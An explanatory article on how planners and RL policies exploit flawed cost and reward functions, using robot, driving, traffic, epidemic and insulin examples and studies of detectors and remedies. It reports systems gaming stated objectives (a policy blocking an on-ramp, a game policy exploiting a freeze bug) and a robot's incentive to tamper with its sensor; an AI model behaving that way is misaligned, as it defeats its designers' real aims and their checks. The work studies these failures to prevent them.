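# How planners exploit the penalties in their cost functions

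## Planners, cost functions and penalty weights

A planner is a program that compares candidate sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes and carries out the one that scores best. Engineers use planners to steer cars, walking robots and wheeled robots that navigate buildings. The score comes from a cost function, a formula that gives each plan a number, where lower is better. Much of the literature uses a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

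The cost function stands in for what the designers want, which they can rarely write down in full. The planner computes only the stated cost, which is the function's value for a given plan. It has no access to the true cost, which is how bad the outcome is by the designers' actual aims. An exploit is a plan with a low stated cost and a high true cost. A planner needs no special machinery to find exploits, because it already searches for plans with a low stated cost.

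### The planning loop

Take a household robot that has to cross a room with a chair in the way. Its designers want it to cross quickly and to leave the furniture alone. Like many robot planners, it runs a loop that engineers call model predictive control:

1. The planner estimates the present state: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the chair stands.
2. It proposes many candidate action sequences (strings of wheel commands, in this case).
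3. It runs each sequence through a model that predicts what would follow.
4. It adds up the cost of each predicted outcome.
5. It picks the cheapest sequence, or blends the cheap ones, and executes only the first action.
6. It looks at the new state, moves the unused remainder of the plan forward by one step as a starting guess, and begins again.

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, ran this loop 40 times a second on a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track, looking two seconds ahead. By their count, sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds at that rate requires about 4.8 million queries to the car model every second. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same cycle, including reusing the shifted plan.

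The model in step 3 can come from physics or data. Williams and colleagues trained a small neural network on 30 minutes of human driving. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes systems that learn the dynamics and the reward from experience. A learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions is called a world model.

Replanning helps the controller handle surprises. When a bump threw the car off its line, the controller slowed sharply and recovered. But replanning doesn't fix a bad cost function, because each new plan is chosen using the same function.

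### Weights as exchange rates

Designers commonly build the cost from a task term, which measures how well the job is going, and a weighted sum of penalties:

cost = task term + w₁ × penalty₁ + w₂ × penalty₂ + …

Each penalty counts or measures something unwanted, and its weight is how much one unit adds to the cost. The household robot has a single penalty, for bumper contacts. Its stated cost is the number of seconds it takes plus w for each contact, so at w = 10 the planner will accept a contact whenever that saves more than ten seconds.

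Suppose the search finds two plans. Plan 1 goes straight across in 40 seconds but hits the chair, so its cost is 40 + w. Plan 2 goes around in 70 seconds without touching anything, so its cost is 70. The designers want Plan 2, and they get it with any w above 30.

A hand-set weight is one that an engineer picks, usually by trying a value, watching the behaviour and adjusting. In Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, one obstacle term has a default weight of 3.81, a "critical" cost of 300 and a collision cost of 1,000,000. Users can tune or replace such terms. The collision cost is presumably set that high to outweigh everything else in the sum, not to estimate how bad a collision would be.

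The racing car also had a hand-set cost, a weighted sum of three terms for track position, speed and stability. Leaving the track added 10,000 to the track term, and sliding at an angle of more than about 42 degrees added 10,000 to the stability term. The full off-track penalty worked in simulation but failed on the real car, because a hard knock could send most of the sampled trajectories off the track, and the search became unstable when it rejected nearly all of them. Williams and colleagues therefore made the penalty shrink by a tenth with each step into the future. They also found that raising the target speed made the car follow its line less closely, because the speed term then counted for more relative to the track term, even though the weights hadn't changed.

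A learned weight is one that an algorithm fits to data, such as people's choices. If people steering the robot by remote control go round the chair when the detour adds 30 seconds, but push past it when the detour adds 60, the algorithm sets w between 30 and 60. The engineer doesn't have to guess the weight, but the algorithm can only set weights for terms already in the formula. Some designers replace the formula with a scorer, a learned model that rates plans or outcomes directly.

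### Two ways to search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for a low-cost plan in rounds. In each round, it draws action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, keeps a fixed number of the best (the "elites") and fits the next round's distribution to those. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* that, with one earlier planner's settings, CEM discards about 55,000 sampled actions at each step. Their version reuses some of the elites and needs 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples. It also executes the first action of the best sequence found, whereas standard CEM executes the average of the elites, which it never scored.

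Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples variations on its current plan and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(S − S_min)/λ). S is the sample's cost, S_min is the lowest cost in the batch, and λ is a setting called the temperature. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) explains that a low temperature gives the best sample most of the weight, while a high one spreads the weight more evenly.

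The choice of search affects behaviour even when the cost function is the same. Williams and colleagues compared a close relative of MPPI with a version of CEM that averaged the best 20% of trajectories equally, so a trajectory that left the track counted as much as one that stayed on it if both were in that 20%. In anticlockwise runs at the highest target speed with the neural-network model, the MPPI-type planner succeeded on every lap and CEM succeeded on 66%, though CEM's successful laps were faster.

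Suppose the household robot's search also finds plan 3, which takes 45 seconds. The robot catches the edge of the rug and drags it, and the chair standing on the rug topples over without the bumper touching it.

| Plan | Seconds | Contacts | Stated cost | At w = 4 | At w = 10 | At w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: straight across, hits the chair | 40 | 1 | 40 + w | 44 | 50 | 140 |
| 2: round the chair | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
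| 3: drags the rug, chair topples | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The planner now selects plan 3 for every w above 5, whether w is 6 or one million. Raising w increases the cost of plan 1 but doesn't change the 25-second gap between plans 2 and 3. An engineer who tested the robot with a weak search, saw it hit the chair and raised w to 100 would have had good evidence that the problem was solved. But a harder search, which tries more candidates or favors the best of them more strongly, is more likely to find a plan like plan 3.

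MPPI softens the choice without reversing it. At w = 100 and a temperature of 10, plan 3 gets 92% of the influence, plan 2 gets 8% and plan 1 almost nothing. At a temperature of 100 the shares are 46%, 36% and 18%, so the extra caution about plan 3 comes with more influence for the plan that hits the chair. (Averaging three such different routes would make a poor plan, and MPPI in practice averages small variations on one. The figures only show the arithmetic.)

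### Four faults

With only plans 1 and 2 available and w = 10, the robot hits the chair because the weight is too low. The formula contains the right term, and the model correctly predicts the contact. Any weight above 30 would prevent the collision.

Plan 3 also leaves the rug in a heap, and the stated cost has no penalty for that. If the designers add v for each displaced rug, plan 3 costs 45 + v, and with v above 25 and w above 30 the planner goes back to plan 2. The half-cheetah, a simulated running animal whose task is to move forward as fast as possible, is a real case of a missing penalty. Strong optimisers commonly make it roll, so Pinneri and colleagues added a heavy penalty on large angles of the joint that sets the body's orientation. This is a sensible patch, but designers can add it only once they know about the rolling.

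The toppled chair suggests that the penalty measures the wrong thing. The designers meant bumper contacts to stand for disturbed furniture, but in plan 3 the chair falls over while the count stays at zero. If a camera counted disturbed chairs instead, plan 3's cost would be 45 + w, always five more than plan 1's. The planner would then never choose plan 3, and the threshold for the intended plan would return to 30. If the designers had only wanted to protect the bumper, the count would be the right measure, and the problem would be a missing penalty for disturbing chairs.

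Even when a cost function has none of these defects, a wrong prediction can lead the planner to choose a bad plan. Suppose the model places the chair slightly to the left of its real position and predicts that the straight route touches nothing. Plan 1 then has a stated cost of 40, so the planner chooses it at every w, and the robot hits the chair. The racing car failed for the same reason. With the neural-network model, the MPPI-type planner failed only when driving clockwise at the highest target speed, where it succeeded on 76% of laps. The network predicted that the car would turn too sharply in the corners, but it actually turned too little. Williams and colleagues think this was probably because the human driver who produced the training data had reacted slightly differently in the two directions.

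Someone who finds the chair on the floor cannot tell from that alone which fault caused it. One check is to run the actual outcome through the cost function. The model was wrong if the resulting cost is much higher than the planner predicted, while a cost that matches the prediction means the weights or the terms are wrong.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For a planner, the stated cost is the measure, and it should track the true cost.

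*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. In regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the best scores also selects the most favourable errors. In extremal failure, optimisation reaches unusual states in which the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal failure, someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain (an example from *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). In adversarial failure, another agent with different goals exploits the choice of measure.

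Plan 3 looks mostly extremal. When a robot just drives around, any chair it has not touched is still standing, and this rule fails only in the unusual case where the robot drags the rug. The plan could also be called causal, since the robot keeps the contact count down in a way that does not protect the chair. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about.

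For planners, the categories are probably most useful for explaining how optimisation exposes a fault, while the four faults show what needs repair. Some faults appear with little optimisation. For example, a weight of 10 gives the wrong answer with only two candidates to choose from.

### Training a policy is optimisation too

A robot can also cross the room without planning, by using a policy, which is a function that maps each situation directly to an action. Its designers can train the policy by rewarding good results over many trials. Training also optimises a stated objective, so a policy rewarded for speed and few bumper contacts can learn to drag the rug. If the trials run in a simulator or a world model, wrong predictions can also affect what the policy learns.

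Researchers draw a related distinction between two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model to choose its next action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives model predictive control as a representative method. In background planning, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the agent interacts with a world model during training to learn a better policy or a better estimate of future reward. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest decision-time methods do worse than their background counterparts, but modern decision-time methods can match or beat theirs when the agent also has to learn or to transfer what it has learned.

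For exploits, the most important difference between training a policy and planning is when the search happens. Training finishes its search before anyone deploys the fixed policy, so testers can look for bad behaviour in advance, but any they find remains until someone retrains the policy. A planner searches afresh in every room, so plan 3 may not exist until the planner runs in a room with a chair on a loose rug. But designers can edit the planner's cost function and see different behaviour on the next pass through the loop.

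It also matters whether the score applies to a signal or to a predicted outcome. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent built to obtain a high reward signal has an incentive to take control of whatever produces the signal. An agent that scores the predicted outcomes of its plans with its current scoring function has no such incentive, because it would use that same function to score a plan to tamper with the function. Suppose the household robot could tape over its bumper switch. If the cost counts predicted signals from the switch, the robot can tape it and drive into the chair without penalty. If the cost counts predicted touches between robot and furniture, the robot gains nothing by taping the switch. Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem of specifying the goal remains. Plan 3 is an example, since it involves no tampering and still wins at 45 whether the cost counts signals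 or touches.

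## What published driving rewards say a crash costs

In the household example, a weight of 10 made one bumper contact count as much as ten seconds. Researchers who train self-driving cars also have to decide how heavily to penalize collisions, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines what their penalties imply. It covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. Knox and colleagues studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward and training set-up, so they had to request the missing details for the other nine.

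The audit uses eight sanity checks, which apply equally to a planner's cost function. Four detect definite faults: the reward gives points for driving habits instead of outcomes, ranks two trips in the opposite order from how people would, implies too high a tolerance for risk, or contains a loophole that a policy can learn. The other four detect warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

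### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One check compares two trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second, but of the nine rewards that allow the calculation, seven give the crash the higher score. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards.)

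The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. That deduction cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate scores of 501 points for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. A policy that can arrive safely still scores best by doing so, because a crash ends the trip and the car gets no points for the second half of the route.

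### Kilometres per collision

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues measure how much risk each one allows by finding its indifference point, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and standing still score the same.

Suppose a reward function gives +1 per kilometre, −100 per crash and 0 for standing still. On a 10-kilometre route, a safe trip scores 10, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. It takes 9.5 safe trips to offset that crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed trip adds 5, so driving scores the same as standing still at one crash per 100 kilometres. This figure is the same for any route length.

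In general, the calculation finds the share p of safe trips at which

score(parked) = p × score(arrive) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

and converts it into a distance of (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length. The 0.5 is the half-route driven before the crash.

| Reward | Route | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 km | −95 | 0 | 10 | 100 km |
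| CARLA | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none: it accepts any crash rate |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 0.02 km | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds (2019) | 0.04 km | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

(For LeTS-Drive's crash the audit prints −515.71, which seems to be a slip. The reward's own formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

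LeTS-Drive therefore has the most cautious reward of the nine, yet a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the authors' estimate for drunk 16 to 17-year-olds in the United States and still score acceptably under it. The comparison is rough because the human estimate starts from police-recorded collisions, while LeTS-Drive penalises any collision with a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle. But unreported minor collisions are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

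The indifference point also depends on the penalty for waiting. LeTS-Drive deducts one point per second, and the audit assumes that the parked car gives up after two minutes. If it waited for 20 minutes instead, the indifference point would drop to about 60 metres. The crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so a collision at almost no speed loses 500 points. A car stuck behind an obstacle for more than about eight minutes would score better by nudging into it and ending the trip. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this failure in general terms, noting that the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision. They still recommend including speed in the collision penalty, because many rewards penalise a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

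### Paying for habits

Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, the practice of adding reward for behaviour that the designers think will lead to good results. The car gained reward for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and lost reward for changing lanes, leaving the centre of its lane or steering away from straight ahead. These incentives are reasonable most of the time, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Under the CARLA reward, a car that ends up entirely in the opposite lane loses two points, 100,000 times the penalty for maximum collision damage.

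Knox and colleagues argue that fuel use and crashes are both outcomes people care about. A fuel penalty could discourage the burst of acceleration that avoids a crash, but if the weights are right, trading one outcome against the other improves the overall result. Lane-centring is different because nobody wants it for its own sake, so a policy can collect more of that reward while the drive gets worse. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged when the extra reward is added. Of the ten papers that the audit studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of them discussed such a guarantee.

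The audit's example of a loophole in practice comes from the racing game. The reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track, and its designers reported that the car always tried to stay in the middle, which kept it off the best racing line. To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring the observed drive and the same drive with only the bad behaviour removed. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

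Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers' rewards, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to tune the reward. If so, the designers checked the reward under weaker optimisation than they later applied, like the engineer who tested the household robot with a weak search.

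### The case for a small penalty

A serious argument for low crash penalties is that they let a beginner keep practising. Under the worked example's reward, a beginner that crashes every 10 kilometres earns 10 points and loses 100 over that distance, so it correctly learns to stay parked and gets no practice. With a penalty of 5, it would net 5 points by driving the same distance, and it could improve.

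Knox and colleagues reply that this objection confuses defining the task with training the policy. Whether a given penalty stops a policy from driving depends on how well the policy drives at the time, but the penalty that defines how bad a crash is should not. Designers could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Or they could fix the true penalty at a level that suits real roads, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the policy improves. This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they list an experiment as future work.

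Other work supports the designers' worry about large penalties, though not their solution. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration or make the problem numerically difficult, and recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough. There is less reason to use a low penalty in a planner with a good model, since it predicts crashes instead of learning from them. Such a planner can still have numerical problems, as the racing car did when its search rejected nearly every sample.

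### Setting a limit instead of a price

An algorithm can also adjust the penalty. The designers set a limit d on the penalised quantity, say one crash per 1,000 kilometres, and the penalty weight becomes a multiplier, λ, which changes after each measurement:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Here C is the measured crash rate and η is a step size. Suppose λ is 100, η is 10 and the policy crashes six times per 1,000 kilometres. The multiplier rises to 100 + 10 × (6 − 1) = 150, so training puts more weight on avoiding crashes. If the rate then drops to 0.5, the multiplier falls to 145. The multiplier is a learned penalty weight, and Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed weight is the special case in which η is zero. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines a driving planner with reinforcement learning, learns a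 separate multiplier for each state, which is zero where the state is safe.

A limit has the advantage of being in units that people understand. Ramirez and colleagues argue that anyone can check or dispute a stated limit, whereas lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. They also found limits easier to hit. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a working weight. They would keep ordinary penalties for soft preferences, which in driving might include a smooth ride.

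Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how the multiplier oscillates and overshoots as it is adjusted, so the policy breaks the limit during training. They damp these swings by also responding to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. A related problem arises if the algorithm solves exactly for the best multiplier while the policy stays fixed. The penalty is then zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, when it jumps to its maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that makes the penalty rise smoothly instead.

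It is also hard to check whether a car meets a strict limit. The audit's figures imply that sober 16 to 17-year-olds have roughly one recorded collision per 75,000 kilometres. If the limit is set at that rate, the algorithm cannot reliably estimate C until the car has driven several times that distance, if only in simulation.

### When a large penalty works like a hard limit

Designers often hope that a huge weight will turn a penalty into a rule. Whether it does depends on what the weight multiplies. Suppose the household robot may touch the furniture once at most, and its planner finds three new routes:

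| Route | Seconds | Contacts | Cost at 10 per contact | Cost at 20 per contact | Cost at 30 per contact after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Tight detour | 60 | 1 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Straight | 40 | 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The tight detour is the fastest route within the limit, but no fixed weight on each contact will select it. It beats the wide detour only at weights below 10 and the straight route only at weights above 20. A plain multiplier doesn't settle on it either. When the multiplier climbs past 15, the robot switches from the straight route to the wide detour. The multiplier then falls, and the robot switches back. Ramirez and colleagues prove that fixed weights fail in the same way on a small continuous problem, and show that a damped multiplier finds the right answer there.

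If the planner penalises only contacts beyond the limit, any weight above 20 selects the tight detour. When the list of routes is finite and at least one meets the limit, some finite weight on the excess will always enforce it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove a version of this for constrained reinforcement learning in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. In a convex problem, where a blend of two solutions is never worse than their average, penalising the excess gives exactly the same solutions as the hard limit once the weight is at least as large as the correct multiplier. They apply this result to the individual updates of a training method, which they report earns more reward and keeps closer to its limits than comparable methods. However, designers don't know the correct multiplier in advance, and they still have to set the method's penalty weight themselves.

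The shape of the penalty matters too. If exceeding a speed limit by e lowers the rest of the cost function by 20e and adds a penalty of κe², the total is lowest at e = 10/κ, so a larger κ makes the violation smaller but never removes it.

### What a limit cannot correct

An adaptive multiplier can correct a penalty that was set too low, as long as C measures what the designers care about. In the room with the loose rug, if the limit is zero bumper contacts, the multiplier rises from zero until it passes 5, when the robot switches from hitting the chair to dragging the rug. The measured violation is now zero, so the multiplier stops rising, even though the chair topples on every run.

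Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study a subtler error in measuring cost. Their algorithm learns the cost from people who compare pairs of trips and label each trip as safe or unsafe. The standard way to learn from comparisons can rank the trips correctly but misjudge the size of the harm. Suppose nine trips each have a true cost of 1 and a tenth, in which one collision leads to several more, has a cost of 91, so the average is 10. A learned model that gives the tenth trip a cost of 11 still ranks it as the worst, but puts the average at 2. If the limit is 5, an algorithm using this model treats the policy as safe and lowers the multiplier.

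Li and colleagues therefore correct the cost model itself by training it to predict a cost well above the limit for every trip labelled unsafe. They report that the learned limits match the true safety requirements better than those of earlier methods. The correction depends on the labels, so it can't account for harm that the people labelling the trips miss.

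## Wrong weights in simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing

Knox and colleagues worked out on paper what published rewards would favour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed rewards by experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, one of the first systematic studies of the problem. They deliberately wrote flaws into the rewards, trained policies of varying capability on them, and scored each policy by a true reward not used in training.

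These systems are trained policies, not planners that search a written cost function. Their closest equivalent to a harder search is a bigger network or a longer training run, though the comparison is loose.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars, while a model of human driving controls the rest. In the epidemic simulator, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of COVID restrictions each day. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. A third policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

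The nine flawed rewards fall into three kinds. A misweighted reward has the right terms but the wrong balance between them, such as too small a penalty on acceleration. A reward with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time as a measure of congestion. A reward with a scope flaw covers too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

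| Simulator | Flaw in the stated reward | Kind | Did the true reward drop? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
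| COVID | Health cost weighted too low | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too low | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces game score | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a drop, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope flaw. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a wrong weight is often less dangerous than a wrong term. This fits the household robot example, where raising the weight on contacts fixed the collision with the chair but not the problem with the rug.

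Pan and colleagues made the policies more capable in four ways. Mostly they varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 in parameter count, depending on the simulator. They also trained the Riverraid policies for longer, let the traffic policy choose its acceleration in finer steps, and gave the epidemic policy better information by increasing the rate of random testing.

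The other three methods mostly agreed with the results for network size. Finer control of acceleration left the stated reward roughly constant while the true reward fell. More testing had much the same effect, but the fall was smaller. The exception was the misweighted Riverraid reward, which the table lists as harmless. With longer training on it, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. A reward that seems safe when one kind of capability is increased may therefore fail when another is.

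Some Riverraid policies also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they collected the reward for surviving without shooting.

### Blocking the on-ramp

In the clearest traffic example, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective is short commutes with gentle acceleration. The stated reward is the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

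Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Highway traffic no longer had to make room, so the average speed went up even though everyone on the ramp was stuck.

An invented example shows how blocking a ramp can raise the average speed while also raising the average travel time. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, all with 1.2 kilometres to go. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 10 metres per second and arrives after 120 seconds. If they stop, the highway cars drive at 12 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. The average speed on the road rises from 10 to 10.8 metres per second, counting the two stopped cars at zero. But after ten minutes the average travel time has reached 150 seconds per car, and it grows for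 as long as the ramp stays blocked. With these numbers, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever the highway cars speed up by more than a ninth.

Pan and colleagues plot the two rewards against network size. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reuses the simulator and reports numbers for the true reward. A policy that imitates human driving scores −2,280, and a policy trained on the true reward scores −930. A policy trained on average speed scores −57,380, about 25 times as bad as the human-like driving. The multiple probably depends on how long the simulation runs, since the stuck cars' commutes never end.

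No weight on average speed would fix this, because the fault is in what the term measures.

### Sudden drops and weak warnings

Pan and colleagues call the change from merging to blocking a phase transition. At some threshold of capability, the policy switches to qualitatively different behaviour, the stated reward jumps and the true reward falls sharply. They found four such transitions among the five rewards that led to a drop in true reward. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to be fine.

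In the insulin case, the change was gradual. The larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but increased the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. They found that the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. The traffic change may have been more abrupt because a car either merges or doesn't, whereas a dose can rise in small steps.

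Some of these drops are arguably not failures. In the insulin case, Pan and colleagues treat cost as the true reward and health risk as the flawed substitute, because a poorer patient may want the cheapest treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health risk as the true reward and cost as the substitute. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly only on political cost, because people may resent strict rules before they see signs of an outbreak. Many people would choose that policy. The ramp is a stronger example of failure, because some drivers never arrive and hardly anyone would want that.

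Pan and colleagues built a test called Polynomaly to see whether a monitor could catch such policies. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. It runs the unknown policy and measures how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situations. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%.

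One detector averaged the differences over the whole run, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. It scored 88.9% on policies that changed lanes too often in a bottleneck, but 52.7% on ramp-blocking and 45.2% on the epidemic. Another used the range of the differences, measured by Hellinger distance. It scored 88.1% on the epidemic and 71.4% on ramp-blocking, but 57.1% on the scope flaw. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a user would have to know what sort of failure to expect before choosing one.

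The test was also fairly easy. Each task had between 10 and 23 policies, and Pan and colleagues left out those they found ambiguous. The detectors could only be applied to policies that already existed, so they could not be used to predict that the next larger policy would behave differently. Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector in training to remove bad behaviour, but they point out that the detector would have to be robust because the policy would be optimised against it.

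### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. Each policy is a point in a space, and each reward function gives the direction in which reward increases. The space has flat boundaries because a policy can't do everything at once.

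A two-dimensional example shows the idea. A cleaning robot has eight minutes, which it can spend vacuuming, dusting or standing idle. The true reward is two points per minute of vacuuming and one per minute of dusting, but the designers swap the weights by mistake. The robot starts with one minute of each, and training takes the steepest route up the stated reward:

| Stage | Vacuuming | Dusting | Stated reward | True reward |
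|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Time runs out | 3 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| End of training | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

While the robot has idle time, more cleaning of either kind raises both the stated reward and the true reward. In the second half of training it has no idle time left, so it can raise the stated reward only by replacing vacuuming with dusting, which lowers the true reward.

The two rewards point in directions only 37 degrees apart. Whenever the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls, the true reward improves until training reaches the first wall. Each wall forces a turn, after which the true reward may fall. The stated reward also rises less steeply after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues show that the less steeply it rises, the more likely the true reward is to fall.

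This explains the rise and fall better than it explains Pan and colleagues' sudden transitions. Karwowski and colleagues optimise harder within a fixed set of policies, whereas a larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot.

They also derive a rule for stopping in time. The designers choose θ, the largest angle by which they think the stated reward could differ from the true one. Training stops when

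gain in stated reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the stated reward's direction

In the cleaning example, that length is √5, or about 2.24, so with θ at 37 degrees the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance. The second would gain 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops at three minutes of vacuuming and five of dusting and keeps its 11 points of true reward.

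The drawback is that the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the designers' weights had been right, the robot would have earned 13 points instead of 16 by stopping there.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to get stated rewards at various distances from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this isn't an estimate of how often real designers' rewards fail. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem.

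That is a large sacrifice, and the guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the designers assumed, the rule may not help. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement, or from the amount of data used to learn the reward.

### Staying near familiar states

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, which designers are more likely to have. In the traffic simulator, this policy imitates human driving.

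Their definition of reward hacking has two conditions. The stated reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, which rules out rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. A policy trained on the stated reward must also end up with a lower true reward than the base policy. The cleaning robot's fall from 11 to 8 would count if the base policy were the one that scored 11, but not if it were the starting point, which scored 3.

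The correlation between average speed and the true reward also depends on the policy. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in their ramp case, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive one under human-like driving. People who drive normally rarely stop on a ramp permanently, so under their driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

The remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the base policy. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually measure this departure by comparing the two policies' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing their occupancy measures instead, which also capture the states that each policy reaches. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks almost identical to it in a comparison of doses, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy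 range.

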